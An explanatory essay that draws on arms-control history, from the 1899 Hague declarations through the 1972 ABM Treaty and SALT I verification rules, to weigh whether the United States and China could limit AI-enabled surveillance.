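# Arms-control precedents and the US-China competition in AI and surveillance

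## What arms control does, and what "surveillance competition" means

Arms control is mutual restraint between states, agreed or tacit, in developing, making, holding or using a military technology. In 1899 governments meeting at The Hague signed declarations against gas-filled projectiles, expanding bullets and explosives dropped from balloons. States have tried to limit new weapons by agreement ever since, through two world wars, the Cold War's nuclear treaties and the landmine campaign of the 1990s.

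Successful arms control is unusual. States mostly compete in military technology with no limits, formal or informal, according to *Artificial Intelligence and Arms Control* (Scharre and Lamberth, 2022), a study for the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank. The best evidence that bitter rivals can agree on limits came from the nuclear treaties between Washington and Moscow, which are no longer in force. New START, which capped both countries' warheads, expired in February 2026, according to *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (Fujimoto and Benz, 2026). Two months later, *Negotiating Nuclear Verification* (Mayhew, Bernstein and colleagues, 2026) found that nothing had replaced it.

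The United States and China compete in artificial intelligence, and both use it for surveillance. AI-enabled surveillance means using machine learning (software that learns patterns from data) to collect, match or interpret data about people, organisations or military forces, at home or abroad. Whether the two countries could limit it, as other rivals limited missiles or poison gas, depends partly on the technology and partly on whom the surveillance harms.

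### Where in a weapon's life a limit can fall

States can restrict a weapon at any stage from research to use in war, and the stage they choose determines what each side must monitor. The last column of the table gives Scharre and Lamberth's 2022 assessments.

| Stage | Example | What the parties gave up | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research and development | Biological Weapons Convention, 1972 | Developing, making and stockpiling biological weapons | Generally successful, with exceptions |
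| Testing | Limited Test Ban Treaty, 1963, and later test bans | Nuclear explosions in the atmosphere, in space and under water | Generally successful, with exceptions |
| Production | Washington Naval Treaty, 1922 | Warships beyond agreed numbers and sizes | Short-lived |
| Deployment | Seabed Treaty, 1971 | Placing nuclear weapons on the ocean floor | Successful |
| Use | Geneva Gas Protocol, 1925 | Using gas and germ weapons in war | Largely successful on the battlefield in the Second World War |
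| Transfer | Missile Technology Control Regime, 1987 | Exporting technology for nuclear-capable missiles and drones | Some success |

Arms control has mostly left basic science unrestricted. In *Arms Control for Artificial Intelligence*, a shorter treatment of the same cases, Lamberth and Scharre point out that the European agreements of 1868 to 1936 did not restrict chemistry or the internal combustion engine, only particular weapons derived from them or ways of using those weapons. Like chemistry and engines, AI is dual-use, meaning that it has both civilian and military or security uses. Lamberth and Scharre compare a rule of "no AI" to a nineteenth-century pledge of "no industrialization". To have any chance of success, a limit would have to name specific applications.

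Whether an arms-control rule is legally binding seems to matter less than one might expect. States broke a binding rule when they bombed undefended cities in the Second World War. The informal Australia Group, set up in 1985 to prevent exports of the means to make chemical and biological weapons, has held up fairly well. During the Cold War, the United States and the Soviet Union held back from deploying anti-satellite weapons and neutron bombs without signing any agreement.

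Confidence-building measures and export controls are related to arms control but distinct from it. A confidence-building measure, such as a hotline or advance notice of a military exercise, reduces misunderstanding without limiting anyone's capability. An export control is a national licensing rule on the sale of listed goods, software or technology abroad. A state can impose one alone or coordinate with others, as members of the Missile Technology Control Regime do. Péczeli (2024) argues that arms control for emerging technologies should manage competition without limiting development, which would mean relying more on lighter measures such as hotlines.

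### How one state checks on another

Monitoring means gathering information about what another state does, and verification means using that information to judge whether the state is keeping an agreement. The Congressional Research Service's *Monitoring and Verification in Arms Control* (2011) divides the process into five parts. The treaty text specifies what each side may have, so analysts know what to look for. Monitoring systems collect data, and analysts sort it and compare sources. Political leaders then decide whether the evidence amounts to a breach. If they think it does, they choose a response, which can range from a private question through diplomatic channels to leaving the treaty. The evidence nearly always has gaps, so the decision about a breach is more political than technical.

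The data comes from national technical means and on-site inspection. National technical means are a state's own satellites, radars and signals collection, which watch another country without entering its territory. The term is a euphemism for part of ordinary spying, and the Congressional Research Service says the United States and Russia would run these systems with or without a treaty. On-site inspection is monitoring by people or instruments that the inspected state admits to its facilities, such as visiting teams, a manned post outside a factory, or sensors, and it happens only where a treaty provides for it. Hosts usually want rules about what inspectors may look at. Inspection is called managed access when those rules let the host shield secrets unrelated to compliance.

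No treaty is perfectly verifiable. From the 1970s, Washington judged verification by whether the United States could detect a militarily significant violation early enough to respond. Timing matters because of breakout, which is leaving or breaking an agreement fast enough to gain an advantage before others can react. American officials designed the inspection rules for nuclear missiles in the 1980s with the possibility in mind that the Soviet Union might hide extra missiles and bring them out later.

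Missiles take factories and time to build, whereas software can be changed quickly. CNAS's web edition of *Artificial Intelligence and Arms Control* (2022) notes that if the difference between a permitted and a forbidden system lies in its software, a state could update the software after inspectors leave. Fujimoto and Benz add that nuclear verification relies on physical measurements that trained experts can check independently, and that AI has no equivalent yet. This is one reason for the interest in compute, the processing capacity used to train or run AI models. Compute can be counted in chips or arithmetic operations, and chips are physical objects that have to be manufactured, shipped and installed.

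Inspections that prove a state's compliance may also reveal weaknesses that an adversary could exploit in an arms race or a war. The political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman built a formal model of this transparency-security trade-off and regard it as an important obstacle to arms control. Lamberth and Scharre adopt their account.

### Three activities under one name

"Surveillance competition" can mean a state watching its own population, a state spying on its rival, or a state or its firms selling surveillance systems to third countries. The same face-matching software might be used in all three, but it harms different people in each.

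When a state watches its own population, the harm falls on residents. They lose privacy, some may face detention or pressure for what they say or whom they meet, and others suffer because a system mistakes them for someone else. A rival state loses very little. It may object on principle or worry about its citizens abroad, but the other country's use of facial recognition in policing barely changes its military position. The rival could still be affected indirectly, since a tool that a government refines at home may later help that government's army or exporters.

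Espionage directly harms the rival's government, armed forces, and companies, as well as the private individuals whose records end up in a foreign database. Both sides can spy and both suffer from it, so they could conceivably trade limits on it. But national technical means, the main way states have checked compliance with their other agreements, are also espionage, and a broad limit on spying would weaken them.

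Sales of surveillance systems to third countries harm mostly the people whom the buying government watches. That government wants the system, and the seller gains revenue and perhaps influence. The seller's rival may lose contracts, or fear that the equipment will send data back to the country that made it. The nearest precedents are the supplier arrangements. Scharre and Lamberth call several of these "security cartels", in which countries that hold a military technology agree not to export it, and so keep their lead over countries that lack it. Members of a missile cartel comply because the spread of missiles could endanger them. It is much less clear that a foreign police force with better cameras endangers its supplier, so suppliers seem to have only a weak motive to restrict surveillance exports.

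These differences matter because states generally rely on reciprocity to enforce arms control, each holding back because the other could answer in kind. *Toward Trustworthy AI Development* (2020) notes that no outside authority can compel a state that breaks an agreement. The evidence for reciprocity is fairly good. Lamberth and Scharre cite James Morrow's study of the laws of war in 48 interstate wars between 1900 and 1991, in which Morrow found that "unilateral restraint is rare" and that a violation by one side almost always brought violations by the other.

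Restraint often fails when the victims cannot retaliate in kind. CNAS notes that Bashar al-Assad gassed his own people in Syria without fear of retribution, and that Germany used gas extensively in the Second World War but never against a power able to retaliate with it. The law sometimes leaves the same gap by letting police use weapons that soldiers may not. Police may use riot-control agents against a crowd, but the Chemical Weapons Convention forbids soldiers to use them as a method of warfare. Expanding bullets, which states renounced for the battlefield in 1899, are now ordinary police ammunition.

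If the United States reduced its domestic surveillance, China would be no safer and would have no reason to restrain itself in return. The same would be true for the United States if China cut back. An agreement would have to benefit both countries in some other way, or cover something that does threaten the other side.

Concern for civilians in other countries has sometimes led states to restrict weapons when fear could not. In 1997, after six years of lobbying by non-governmental groups, 122 states signed a treaty banning anti-personnel landmines, and its parties have since removed or destroyed more than 53 million of them. But the United States, Russia and China had not joined as of 2022, according to Scharre and Lamberth, so the treaty is an awkward model for a deal between the United States and China. Rulers have also restricted weapons at home to keep political control, as the Tokugawa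 shoguns of Japan did when they effectively stopped the production of firearms for about 250 years. Surveillance strengthens whoever already governs, so the same motive would encourage rulers to expand it.

### Why some limits last

Scharre and Lamberth sort the causes of successful arms control into desirability and feasibility. Desirability depends on a weapon's military value weighed against its "horribleness", which covers cruel injuries, indiscriminate effects, and instability in a crisis or in the political order. States have mostly given up gas but kept nuclear weapons, which are far more destructive, because nuclear weapons are much more useful to them. Feasibility depends on whether the limit is clear, whether states can comply with it and verify that others do, and how many states have to take part.

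Flat bans on gas or blinding lasers have lasted better than rules that allowed submarines and bombers in some circumstances and forbade them in others. Early in the Second World War, Germany and Britain both held back from bombing cities, until German aircraft strayed off course in August 1940 and hit central London by mistake. Britain then bombed Berlin, and the Blitz followed. Soviet-American treaties lasted despite very complicated rules, probably because only two governments had to agree and the rules governed peacetime arsenals.

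Scharre and Lamberth drew their criteria from earlier work by the legal scholars Sean Watts and Rebecca Crootof and from the historical record, then used the criteria to explain that same record. Their appendix summarises the record in more than forty entries, with verdicts such as "mixed success". Nobody has tested the criteria on other cases, so they work better as a checklist than as a predictive theory. For reading the history, the criteria reduce to four questions.

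- Do both sides gain from restraint? Military value and horror both belong here, and the gains need not be equal or friendly. Maurer (2018), in *The Purposes of Arms Control*, distinguishes agreements that aim at disarmament, at stability and at advantage, and finds that the lasting ones often served several aims at once. In the naval treaties between the world wars the United States and Britain held Japan to six ships' worth of strength for every ten of theirs.
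- Is the line clear? Much depends on distinguishability, or how easily one can tell a technology's restricted use from its permitted use. A line that a navigator can cross by accident, as over London, is also a poor one.
- Can a breach be seen? It has to be visible soon enough for the other side to respond before breakout pays off.
- Does looking expose too much? The answer turns largely on integration, meaning how deeply a technology is built into a state's military forces and civilian economy. An inspector who must examine a system that also runs an army's logistics will learn about the logistics.

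Scharre and Lamberth mention the danger of exposure as a reason states resist inspection, but they don't make it a separate criterion. It is a separate question here because a limit that is checkable in principle can still fail if neither side will allow inspection. The number of states needed is already settled for a bargain between Washington and Beijing, but it matters again for exports. A buyer whom both refuse can turn to a supplier in another country, so restraint has to be worthwhile for that supplier's government too.

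## Gas, warships and the first limits on new weapons, 1899 to 1936

Russia called the Hague conference of 1899 partly to save money. Germany and Austria-Hungary had recently acquired quick-firing artillery, and the Russian army could not easily afford to match them. The conference produced three short declarations on particular weapons, but it did not stop the arms race. How well each declaration lasted depended a good deal on what its signatories had to give up.

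### The Hague declarations

In *Declaration (IV,1)* of 1899, states agreed not to bomb from balloons, or by "other new methods of a similar nature", for five years. The ban applied only between parties, and it lapsed if an outside state joined the war. Few armies at the time had much ability to bomb from the air. By 1907, when a second Hague conference considered renewing the ban, aircraft had begun to look useful. France, Germany, Italy, Japan and Russia did not sign or ratify the renewal, according to lagen.nu's *Hague Declaration (IV,1) prohibiting Projectiles from Balloons, 1899*, an entry in a Swedish legal database. Britain and the United States were the only great powers that did. The renewal was to last until a third peace conference, which never met, so it is formally still in force. It restrained nobody in the First World War, when German airships and aeroplanes bombed Belgian,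 French and British cities and the Allies bombed German ones.

The gas declaration had no expiry date, though a state could leave on a year's notice. Parties to the *Declaration (IV,2) concerning Asphyxiating Gases* renounced "projectiles the sole object of which" was to spread asphyxiating or harmful gases. This wording did not cover shells that also scattered shrapnel, or gas released from cylinders.

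Both sides soon tested the rule. French troops fired tear-gas rifle grenades in August 1914, according to *Gas Warfare* in the academic encyclopedia 1914-1918-online. German gunners fired irritant shells at the British that October and at the Russians in January 1915, with little effect. On 22 April 1915, German soldiers under the chemist Fritz Haber opened cylinders of chlorine at Ypres and let the wind carry it over the Allied lines. In May a member of parliament asked whether any convention forbade gas that did not come from a projectile. Harold Tennant, a junior war minister, conceded that the terms covered only projectiles, but said the object had obviously been to stop the gas, however an army spread it, according to Hansard (1915). In September the British released chlorine from cylinders at Loos.

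Over the war, artillery and mortar rounds delivered most of the gas, which was roughly the method the parties to the declaration had renounced. In the four countries with dependable figures (France, Germany, Britain and the United States), gas killed or wounded about 496,000 people. The declaration had stopped mattering in 1915, though it formally remained binding until 1917, when the United States, which had never joined it, entered the war.

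The third declaration, on bullets that expand or flatten easily in the body, did better, and it also required states to give up the least. The Indian army's arsenal at Dum Dum, near Calcutta, had developed such a bullet in 1896 because newer small-calibre rounds often failed to stop a charging man. Few other armies used them, so most delegations could vote for a ban without losing anything. Britain and the United States held out, but Britain joined in August 1907, after it had dropped its plans to use the bullets in combat.

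During the war each side accused the other of breaking this rule. After a German complaint the British withdrew one flat-nosed revolver round from the front, according to 1914-1918-online's *Expanding Bullets* (2015), but they kept other unjacketed cartridges that were also likely to expand. Coupland and Loye (2003), in *The 1899 Hague Declaration concerning expanding bullets*, know of no proven violation and suggest that the treaty could count as effective by that standard. The standard is generous, because by 1914 the main armies had adopted pointed bullets for their better flight, and these often tumbled inside the body and could wound as badly as a dum-dum. Coupland and Loye say that keeping to the treaty's strict wording does not always prevent the injuries it was meant to prevent. A limit on one named surveillance technique would have the same weakness, since a police force that gave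 up face matching could still follow people by their phones or number plates.

### A ban on use without inspectors

Governments tried again after the war. In 1922 the naval powers signed a treaty that banned gas and restricted submarines, but it never took effect because France objected to the submarine rules. In May 1925, at a Geneva conference on the arms trade, the United States proposed a ban on exporting gas for use in war. Arms Control Law's *The Geneva Protocol at 90, Part 1* (2015) describes how the delegates, rather unexpectedly, ran into the dual-use problem, because an export rule for chemicals would also affect civilian industry and science. France suggested a protocol banning the use of gas instead, and Poland had germ warfare added to the ban. The delegates signed the Geneva Protocol on 17 June 1925.

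The parties promised not to use gas or germ weapons in war against one another. *Geneva Protocol*, a guide from the Nuclear Threat Initiative, points out that they could still develop, make and store them. The Protocol also has no verification mechanism. This mattered less for gas on a battlefield, because the casualties were evidence of its use. Surveillance rarely leaves such obvious evidence. People may never learn that a camera has matched their faces, or a ministry that another state has copied its email.

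Many governments ratified with reservations. France's reservations, from May 1926, were typical. France would be bound only towards other parties, and no longer towards any enemy whose forces or allies broke the Protocol. Between two states with reservations like these, if one used gas, the other could lawfully use it in return. They had in effect promised only not to use gas first, and NTI accordingly describes the Protocol as generally a ban on first use. The Protocol also allowed stockpiles, which made the threat of retaliation believable.

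The threat of retaliation was missing where the Protocol failed. From December 1935 Italian aircraft dropped mustard gas on Ethiopian soldiers and civilians, although both countries were parties to the Protocol. Ethiopia had no gas of its own to retaliate with. Italy defended itself by alleging Ethiopian atrocities, including the use of dum-dum bullets. Ethiopia had joined the bullet declaration only in August 1935, according to *Rule 77. Expanding Bullets*, a legal study by the International Committee of the Red Cross. Japan, which had signed the Protocol but not ratified it, used gas in China from 1937, and Iraq used it against Iran in the 1980s. The Protocol also did not cover civil conflicts, so a government could gas its own people without violating it. The Chemical Weapons Convention later closed that gap.

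### Counting battleships

The Washington Naval Treaty of February 1922 limited what rivals could own in peacetime. The United States, Britain and Japan were all planning battleships they could barely afford, and Scharre and Lamberth cite avoiding a costly naval race as a primary motive. The treaty covered capital ships, defined as warships other than aircraft carriers that displaced more than 10,000 tons or had guns larger than 8 inches. The United States and Britain could each have 525,000 tons of capital ships, Japan 315,000, and France and Italy 175,000 each. No new capital ship could exceed 35,000 tons or carry guns larger than 16 inches. The treaty listed by name the ships each navy could keep, and with a few exceptions the parties stopped building capital ships for ten years.

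Negotiators also had to agree on how to measure a ship's tonnage, since navies did it in different ways. They settled on "standard displacement", the weight of a finished ship with its crew, guns, ammunition and stores aboard but without fuel or reserve water for its boilers. Leaving out fuel suited navies whose ships had to cross oceans.

The Washington Naval Treaty did not limit the total tonnage of cruisers and other warships up to 10,000 tons, and navies almost at once began competing to build cruisers of that weight with the largest guns allowed. Talks in Geneva in 1927 failed because Britain wanted many small cruisers to guard its trade routes and the United States wanted fewer large ones. The London Naval Treaty of 1930 capped total tonnage in cruisers, destroyers and submarines for the United States, Britain and Japan, and extended the pause in battleship building to the end of 1936.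 France and Italy did not agree to the new totals.

The 1930 London treaty allowed Japan about 60 percent of the American tonnage in heavy cruisers, about 70 percent in lighter ships, and equality in submarines. Many Japanese naval officers thought this too little. In November 1930 a nationalist shot Hamaguchi Osachi, the prime minister who had pushed the treaty through. Japan gave notice in December 1934 that it would leave the Washington treaty, and in January 1936 its delegates walked out of a second London conference when the other countries refused it an equal fleet. Britain, the United States and France then signed a treaty that limited the size of ships and guns and required advance notice of building plans, but no longer limited total tonnage. The Washington and London limits on fleet size lapsed at the end of 1936.

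### Why spies were enough for battleships and nothing else

None of these treaties provided for inspection. *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman, 2019) draws on government papers and histories of the period to explain why the powers agreed to limit large warships without it but reached no deal on armies or air forces. A battleship took years to build, usually in the open, so spies and newspapers could follow its progress and other governments had time to respond. The Admiralty, which ran the British navy, thought inspection "clearly unnecessary" for counting ships or measuring guns. American officials agreed, and the French observed that a country could hardly lay a keel without the world knowing.

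Weight was harder to judge. The Admiralty accepted that spies would miss a small excess but expected them to notice a large one, and several cruisers declared at 10,000 tons did weigh more. The Admiralty may have been too confident about large excesses. When Japan began building the battleship *Yamato* in 1937, after the limits had lapsed, workers hid the hull behind screens. Foreign navies knew that Japan was building a battleship, but they did not establish before the war that it displaced more than 60,000 tons.

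Armies and aircraft could not be counted even roughly. A country with conscription could call up trained civilians at short notice, and factories that made airliners could switch to making bombers. American officials ruled out direct limits on military aircraft because nobody could verify where the civilian industry ended. AI-enabled surveillance resembles aircraft much more than battleships, because shops, police forces and intelligence agencies use similar cameras, servers and software.

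Inspectors might have closed the gap. Allied officials had supervised Germany's disarmament under the Treaty of Versailles, and Coe and Vaynman find that the British and the French believed this supervision had worked. They may have overrated it, since from the mid-1920s Germany trained pilots in the Soviet Union, where the inspectors had no access. France insisted on inspection in any wider agreement because it needed to be sure that Germany stayed weaker.

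Britain refused inspection for reasons its ministers would not have given in public. The Admiralty warned in 1932 that some stocks of war material had fallen to "a dangerously low level", which was acceptable only while other countries did not know. The minister in charge of the navy called it the "bareness of the cupboard". Under the Locarno treaty of 1925, Britain had promised to help France if Germany attacked, and a French inspector who saw the shortages might conclude that the promise was worth little. The United States similarly feared that Japanese inspectors would learn too much about its defences in the Philippines.

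Officials wrote these papers for each other and admitted unflattering things in them, so they are better evidence than conference speeches, though most of them are British. Britain's fears explain why it opposed inspection, but it is less clear that a general treaty would have followed if it had dropped its opposition. Inspection was not the only obstacle. Germany demanded equality in arms, which France would not grant, and left the World Disarmament Conference in October 1933.

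### The telegrams of 1921

Spying on dockyards helped every party to the naval treaty see that the others were keeping to it. The United States also spied on the negotiations in 1921, for its own benefit. Charles Evans Hughes, the Secretary of State, opened the Washington conference that November by proposing ten tons each for the United States and Britain to every six for Japan. The Japanese delegation asked for seven. In New York, a small codebreaking office under Herbert Yardley was reading the delegation's telegrams. In one, sent on 28 November, Tokyo told the delegates to hold out for seven, then try for six and a half, and accept six if they had to, preferably in return for a freeze on fortifications in the Pacific.

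Hughes held firm, and in December Japan accepted a ratio of ten to six. It is hard to tell how much the telegram affected the result. A ratio of ten to seven would have allowed Japan 367,500 tons, 52,500 more than it got, or one and a half battleships of the largest permitted size. If the real alternative to six was six and a half, the difference was less than one ship. Hughes had made his offer in public before Tokyo sent the telegram, and he might have held to it even if he had never read the message. Japan also got the freeze on fortifications and kept the *Mutsu*, a new battleship that Hughes had wanted scrapped. The codebreaking probably improved the American bargain a little, but it did not produce the treaty and played no part in checking compliance with it.

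Yardley described the episode in a memoir in 1931, after the State Department had withdrawn his funding. The book sold well in Japan, where opponents of the naval treaties could now accuse the Americans of cheating in the negotiations.

### Did the treaty bind only the honest?

Critics of an AI agreement with China cite the naval treaty as a warning. *AI Dialogue with China*, a commentary from the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank in Washington, argues that the treaty shifted competition in favour of whoever was willing to defect, rather than inhibiting it. By its account, Japan withdrew in 1934 and began to build without limit, after the other navies had spent years planning around the treaty's rules.

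The dates do not fit this account well. Japan gave notice in 1934, but the limits stayed in force for two more years. It laid down the *Yamato* in November 1937, about a week after the United States had laid down a new battleship of its own. The treaty also did little to hold back American shipbuilding in the early 1930s, because Congress had not funded all the ships the limits allowed and did not authorise a fleet of full treaty size until March 1934. Japan also left openly, giving the notice the treaty required. The limits lasted only while each party still wanted them, which is a different problem from secret cheating.

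R Street would have a stronger case if it looked at bases. The United States had agreed not to strengthen its defences in Guam and the Philippines, and forts and harbours take years to build, so Japan kept some of its advantage after the treaty ended. But the treaty was only partly responsible for the weak defences, because Congress refused money for Guam's harbour in 1939, when no treaty forbade the work.

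Still, according to Coe and Vaynman, the great powers spent less on large warships for more than a decade, even while they went on arming in other ways. This was a modest success, limited to one class of ship, and it depended on having something to count. R Street argues that AI has no equivalent of naval tonnage, and that a research programme that obeyed an AI treaty would look the same as one that broke it. This is a more serious objection to the naval precedent than Japan's exit, and the failure to limit aircraft between the wars supports it.

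## How spying became part of nuclear arms control, 1946 to 1972

Spies and newspapers had been good enough for counting battleships, but few officials thought they would be enough for atomic bombs. Bombs were small, the Soviet Union was a closed country, and a handful of hidden weapons could destroy several cities. For most of the next quarter-century, the United States asked for inspections, which the Soviet Union called espionage. In 1972 the two countries agreed to check compliance through a kind of espionage that both already practised.

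### Who would go first in 1946

The American plan started from doubts about inspection. In March 1946 a State Department group under Dean Acheson and David Lilienthal argued that inspectors alone could not police atomic plants under national control. The group proposed that an international authority own the world's uranium and run every plant that could contribute to a bomb. The authority would spread those plants among several countries so that no single state would hold them all if the scheme collapsed.

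Bernard Baruch, a financier President Truman had appointed as his negotiator, presented an altered version to the UN Atomic Energy Commission on 14 June. In his speech, reproduced in Atomic Archive's *The Baruch Plan* (1946), he explained how international ownership would simplify monitoring. If dangerous work were legal only for the international authority, any national plant doing it would be an "unambiguous danger signal", and inspectors would not need to work out what the plant's owner intended.

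Baruch also wanted violators punished swiftly, with no veto in the UN Security Council to protect them. The United States would stop making bombs and dispose of those it had only once the control system was working. According to Zaidi and Dafoe (2021), in *International Control of Powerful Technology*, the plan's first step was a survey of Soviet resources, so Moscow would have revealed secrets before Washington gave up much. They call this a "hidden U.S. veto" because the United States could have abandoned the process partway with little loss.

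Andrei Gromyko, the Soviet delegate, responded five days later by proposing the reverse sequence. States would ban atomic weapons and destroy their stocks within three months. Measures to check compliance would come only after the ban was in force, according to the Department of Energy's *Negotiating International Control*. Since only the United States had bombs to destroy, it would have disarmed without knowing whether Soviet scientists were still trying to build one. Gromyko also insisted on keeping the veto.

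A timetable of small matching steps probably would not have saved the plan, though it might have looked fairer. In August 1945 Stalin had ordered a crash programme to build a bomb. The Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan*, which draws on his papers, shows that he approved international inspection in principle in November 1946, but within the Security Council system, where he had a veto. Gromyko said forty years later that he was certain Stalin would not have given up his own bomb. Some Americans were just as unwilling to give up theirs. General Leslie Groves, who had run the wartime bomb project, expected the Soviet Union to need another ten or twenty years to build one, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2005), and a monopoly that long seemed worth keeping.

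At the end of December the commission backed Baruch's proposals by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining. The Soviet veto in the Security Council meant the plan went no further. The Soviet Union first tested an atomic bomb in August 1949.

### Open Skies and the U-2

By 1955 both countries had growing nuclear arsenals. At a Geneva summit that July, President Dwight Eisenhower told Soviet leaders that his government knew of no inspection method that could confirm that nuclear weapons had been eliminated. As a smaller step, Eisenhower (1955), in *Statement on Disarmament Presented at the Geneva Conference*, proposed that each country give the other a "complete blueprint" of its military establishments and let the other's aircraft photograph its territory. The plan, soon known as Open Skies, limited no weapons but was meant to reassure each side that the other was not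 preparing a surprise attack.

Nikita Khrushchev, the Soviet party leader, rejected Eisenhower's proposal for inspection flights over the buffet the same evening. *Memorandum of the Conversation at the Buffet, Palais des Nations, Geneva* (Bohlen, 1955), written by the American ambassador to Moscow, described the Soviet reaction as "100 percent negative". Khrushchev said that the flights would only confirm the fragments of information each side's intelligence service already had, while armaments stayed as they were. Eisenhower told Marshal Zhukov that during the war he would have given a great many rubles for good photographs of enemy positions. Zhukov and Khrushchev agreed, but said that this applied to wartime.

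Khrushchev had a reasonable case, because a photograph showing that a bomber base was not preparing an attack would also show where to bomb it. The United States also stood to learn more from the exchange, since Americans already published much of what the Soviet Union kept secret. Russia, the United States and other countries signed an Open Skies Treaty in 1992, after the Cold War had ended.

The United States took the photographs anyway. On 4 July 1956 the CIA began flying its U-2 spy plane over Soviet territory at about 20 kilometres, higher than Soviet fighters could climb. In his memoir *The U-2 Program*, Orlov, a retired Soviet air-defence colonel, recalls that radar tracked the flights from the first day. Moscow sent a protest note on 10 July, but according to the State Department's *U-2 Overflights and the Capture of Francis Gary Powers, 1960*, a louder complaint would have drawn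 attention to its inability to shoot the aircraft down.

Some of the photographs were reassuring because they showed that the Soviet Union had only a modest capacity to build long-range bombers and, by early 1960, that it was deploying intercontinental missiles very slowly. American newspapers were then reporting fears that the United States had fallen behind. The flights gave only the United States some of the benefits that Eisenhower had promised both sides under Open Skies.

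On 1 May 1960 a Soviet missile brought down a U-2 near Sverdlovsk. American officials said a weather plane had strayed, until Khrushchev announced that he had the pilot, Francis Gary Powers, alive. A summit was due to open in Paris about two weeks later, with a nuclear test ban among the possible subjects. Khrushchev demanded an apology and an end to the flights, Eisenhower refused to apologise, and the Soviet delegation went home. One-sided spying had helped to wreck a meeting that might have produced some agreed monitoring. According to Time's *High Cards*, Eisenhower had meant to offer the U-2 to the United Nations for open-skies inspection and give up flights over the Soviet Union in return, but he never made the offer.

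### Three inspections or seven

Talks on ending nuclear tests opened in Geneva in 1958. Tests in the open air were fairly easy to detect from outside a country because aircraft could collect the radioactive debris. Underground tests left mainly a tremor, which analysts had to distinguish from an earthquake using seismograph records. An explosion pushes rock outward in every direction, while an earthquake usually comes from rock slipping along a fault, so analysts can tell them apart if the signal is strong and clear. Signals from small tremors recorded at distant stations often lacked the detail needed to do this.

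Inspectors could settle doubtful cases by visiting the site and looking for radioactivity. For the Soviet government, this meant letting foreigners travel deep into the country after suspicious tremors. *Proving the Negative* (Daley 2026) recounts that in early 1963 Khrushchev was offering three such visits a year and Washington was asking for seven. They also disagreed about inspection procedures and treaty language, so compromising on five visits might not have been enough to reach an agreement.

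Washington had earlier asked for about twenty visits a year. It lowered that number partly because of better data on how many Soviet earthquakes might be mistaken for tests, but no seismic measurement showed that seven visits were safe and three dangerous. Daley draws here on Nancy Gallagher's history of the politics of nuclear verification, where Gallagher argues that technical capability alone does not determine what counts as "adequate". Instruments have detection limits and evasion has drawbacks for the country attempting it, but officials and legislators decide how much of the remaining risk to accept.

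The dispute over cavity decoupling shows how such arguments work. A bomb set off in a large enough underground cavity sends a weaker shock into the surrounding rock, so distant seismographs record a smaller tremor. The effect was real, but its usefulness to a cheat depended on the geology, the cost of digging the cavity and the other traces the work would leave. Opponents of a test ban assumed conditions that favoured the cheat and argued that any remaining chance of evasion was reason enough to reject a ban. Supporters stressed the difficulty of the trick and the consequences for a government that was caught. The US Senate must also approve treaties by a two-thirds vote, so sceptics in Washington could hold out for more inspections than Moscow would grant.

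Gallagher's point is consistent with the technical problem being real. A government that wanted a ban badly enough might have accepted three visits, but it would still have missed some small tests. In August 1963 the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union avoided the issue by banning the tests they could detect from outside each other's territory, which were those in the atmosphere, in space and under water. The treaty left out underground tests, the only kind for which they had thought visits necessary, and testing moved underground.

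### How satellites became acceptable

In August 1960, less than four months after losing Powers's aircraft, the United States recovered its first film from a photographic satellite. Moscow at first saw such satellites as no different in principle from the U-2. American officials had expected this, according to SIPRI's *Technology and politics*, a chapter of a mid-1980s study of verification. They advertised the civilian benefits of observing the earth from space and began work on an anti-satellite weapon, partly to deter Soviet attacks. From 1961 the Kennedy administration also stopped officials from discussing photographic satellites in public.

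In 1963 the Soviet Union dropped its objection to satellite reconnaissance. It never explained why or formally discussed the question with the United States. Treating satellites differently from aircraft was odd, because satellite pictures were in many ways as good as a U-2's and American planners used them to choose nuclear targets. SIPRI thinks the most likely explanation is that Soviet leaders saw how useful satellites would be to them. The Soviet Union had begun flying its own photographic satellites in 1962 and could use them to watch other countries and distant wars as well as the United States.

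Two other things probably helped. The Soviet Union could stop a satellite from taking pictures only by physically attacking it, which would have been an act of aggression. And because Washington said nothing about its satellites, Soviet officials could tolerate them without a public humiliation like the one in 1960. Jimmy Carter was the first president to admit, in 1978, that American satellites were photographing the Soviet Union. The evidence for Soviet motives is thin, but self-interest explains the timing better than a change of principle, since Moscow still treated spy plane flights as illegal.

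### What the 1972 texts protected

On 26 May 1972 Richard Nixon and Leonid Brezhnev signed two agreements in Moscow. The Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty limited defences against long-range missiles. The Interim Agreement from the first Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT I) froze the number of long-range missile launchers for five years. Neither agreement allowed either country to send inspectors into the other. Article XII of the ABM Treaty, which the University of Minnesota Human Rights Library reproduces, set out three rules, and Article V of the Interim Agreement repeated them almost word for word.

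The opening paragraph requires each party to use "national technical means of verification at its disposal" to provide assurance of compliance, in keeping with generally recognised principles of international law. The reference to law excluded the U-2, since an aircraft that enters another state's airspace without permission breaks the law. The clause covered satellites, although neither text mentions them. The words "at its disposal" let each country use whatever equipment it had, so the better-equipped side could see more.

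The second paragraph forbade each country to interfere with the other's national technical means when they operated as the first paragraph required, so neither could lawfully blind a satellite that was checking the agreement. The third forbade "deliberate concealment measures" only if they impeded verification. Neither agreement limited tanks, so either country could still hide a tank factory. Under the Interim Agreement, in a copy from the Aerospace Corporation (2021), neither country had to change its current construction, assembly, conversion or overhaul practices, so a shipyard that already built submarines under a roof could go on doing so.

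Neither text defines national technical means, though the negotiators defined missile-defence radars in minute detail. American officials feared that a list would reveal sensitive methods and leave unlisted ones unprotected. Former American negotiators thought that Moscow did not want to legitimise American listening stations in countries near its borders. Soviet writers maintained that watching for compliance was lawful but gathering military intelligence was not. That distinction would have been hard to apply, because the same photograph could serve both purposes.

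The negotiators even exempted monitoring equipment from one of the treaty's limits. The limit applied to large phased-array radars, which steer their beams electronically and can guide missile defences. Outside permitted sites, a radar's average output in watts multiplied by its antenna area in square metres could not exceed three million. Agreed Statement F, in the Federation of American Scientists copy, makes an exception for radars that track objects in space or serve as national technical means. In 1983 American satellites found a huge radar under construction near Krasnoyarsk, in Siberia. Moscow said that it was for tracking space objects, and admitted only in 1989 that it broke the treaty. Satellite photographs could show the building but could not establish its purpose. The treaty had set up a Standing Consultative Commission where the two governments could discuss such questions,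 which NTI calls "ambiguous situations".

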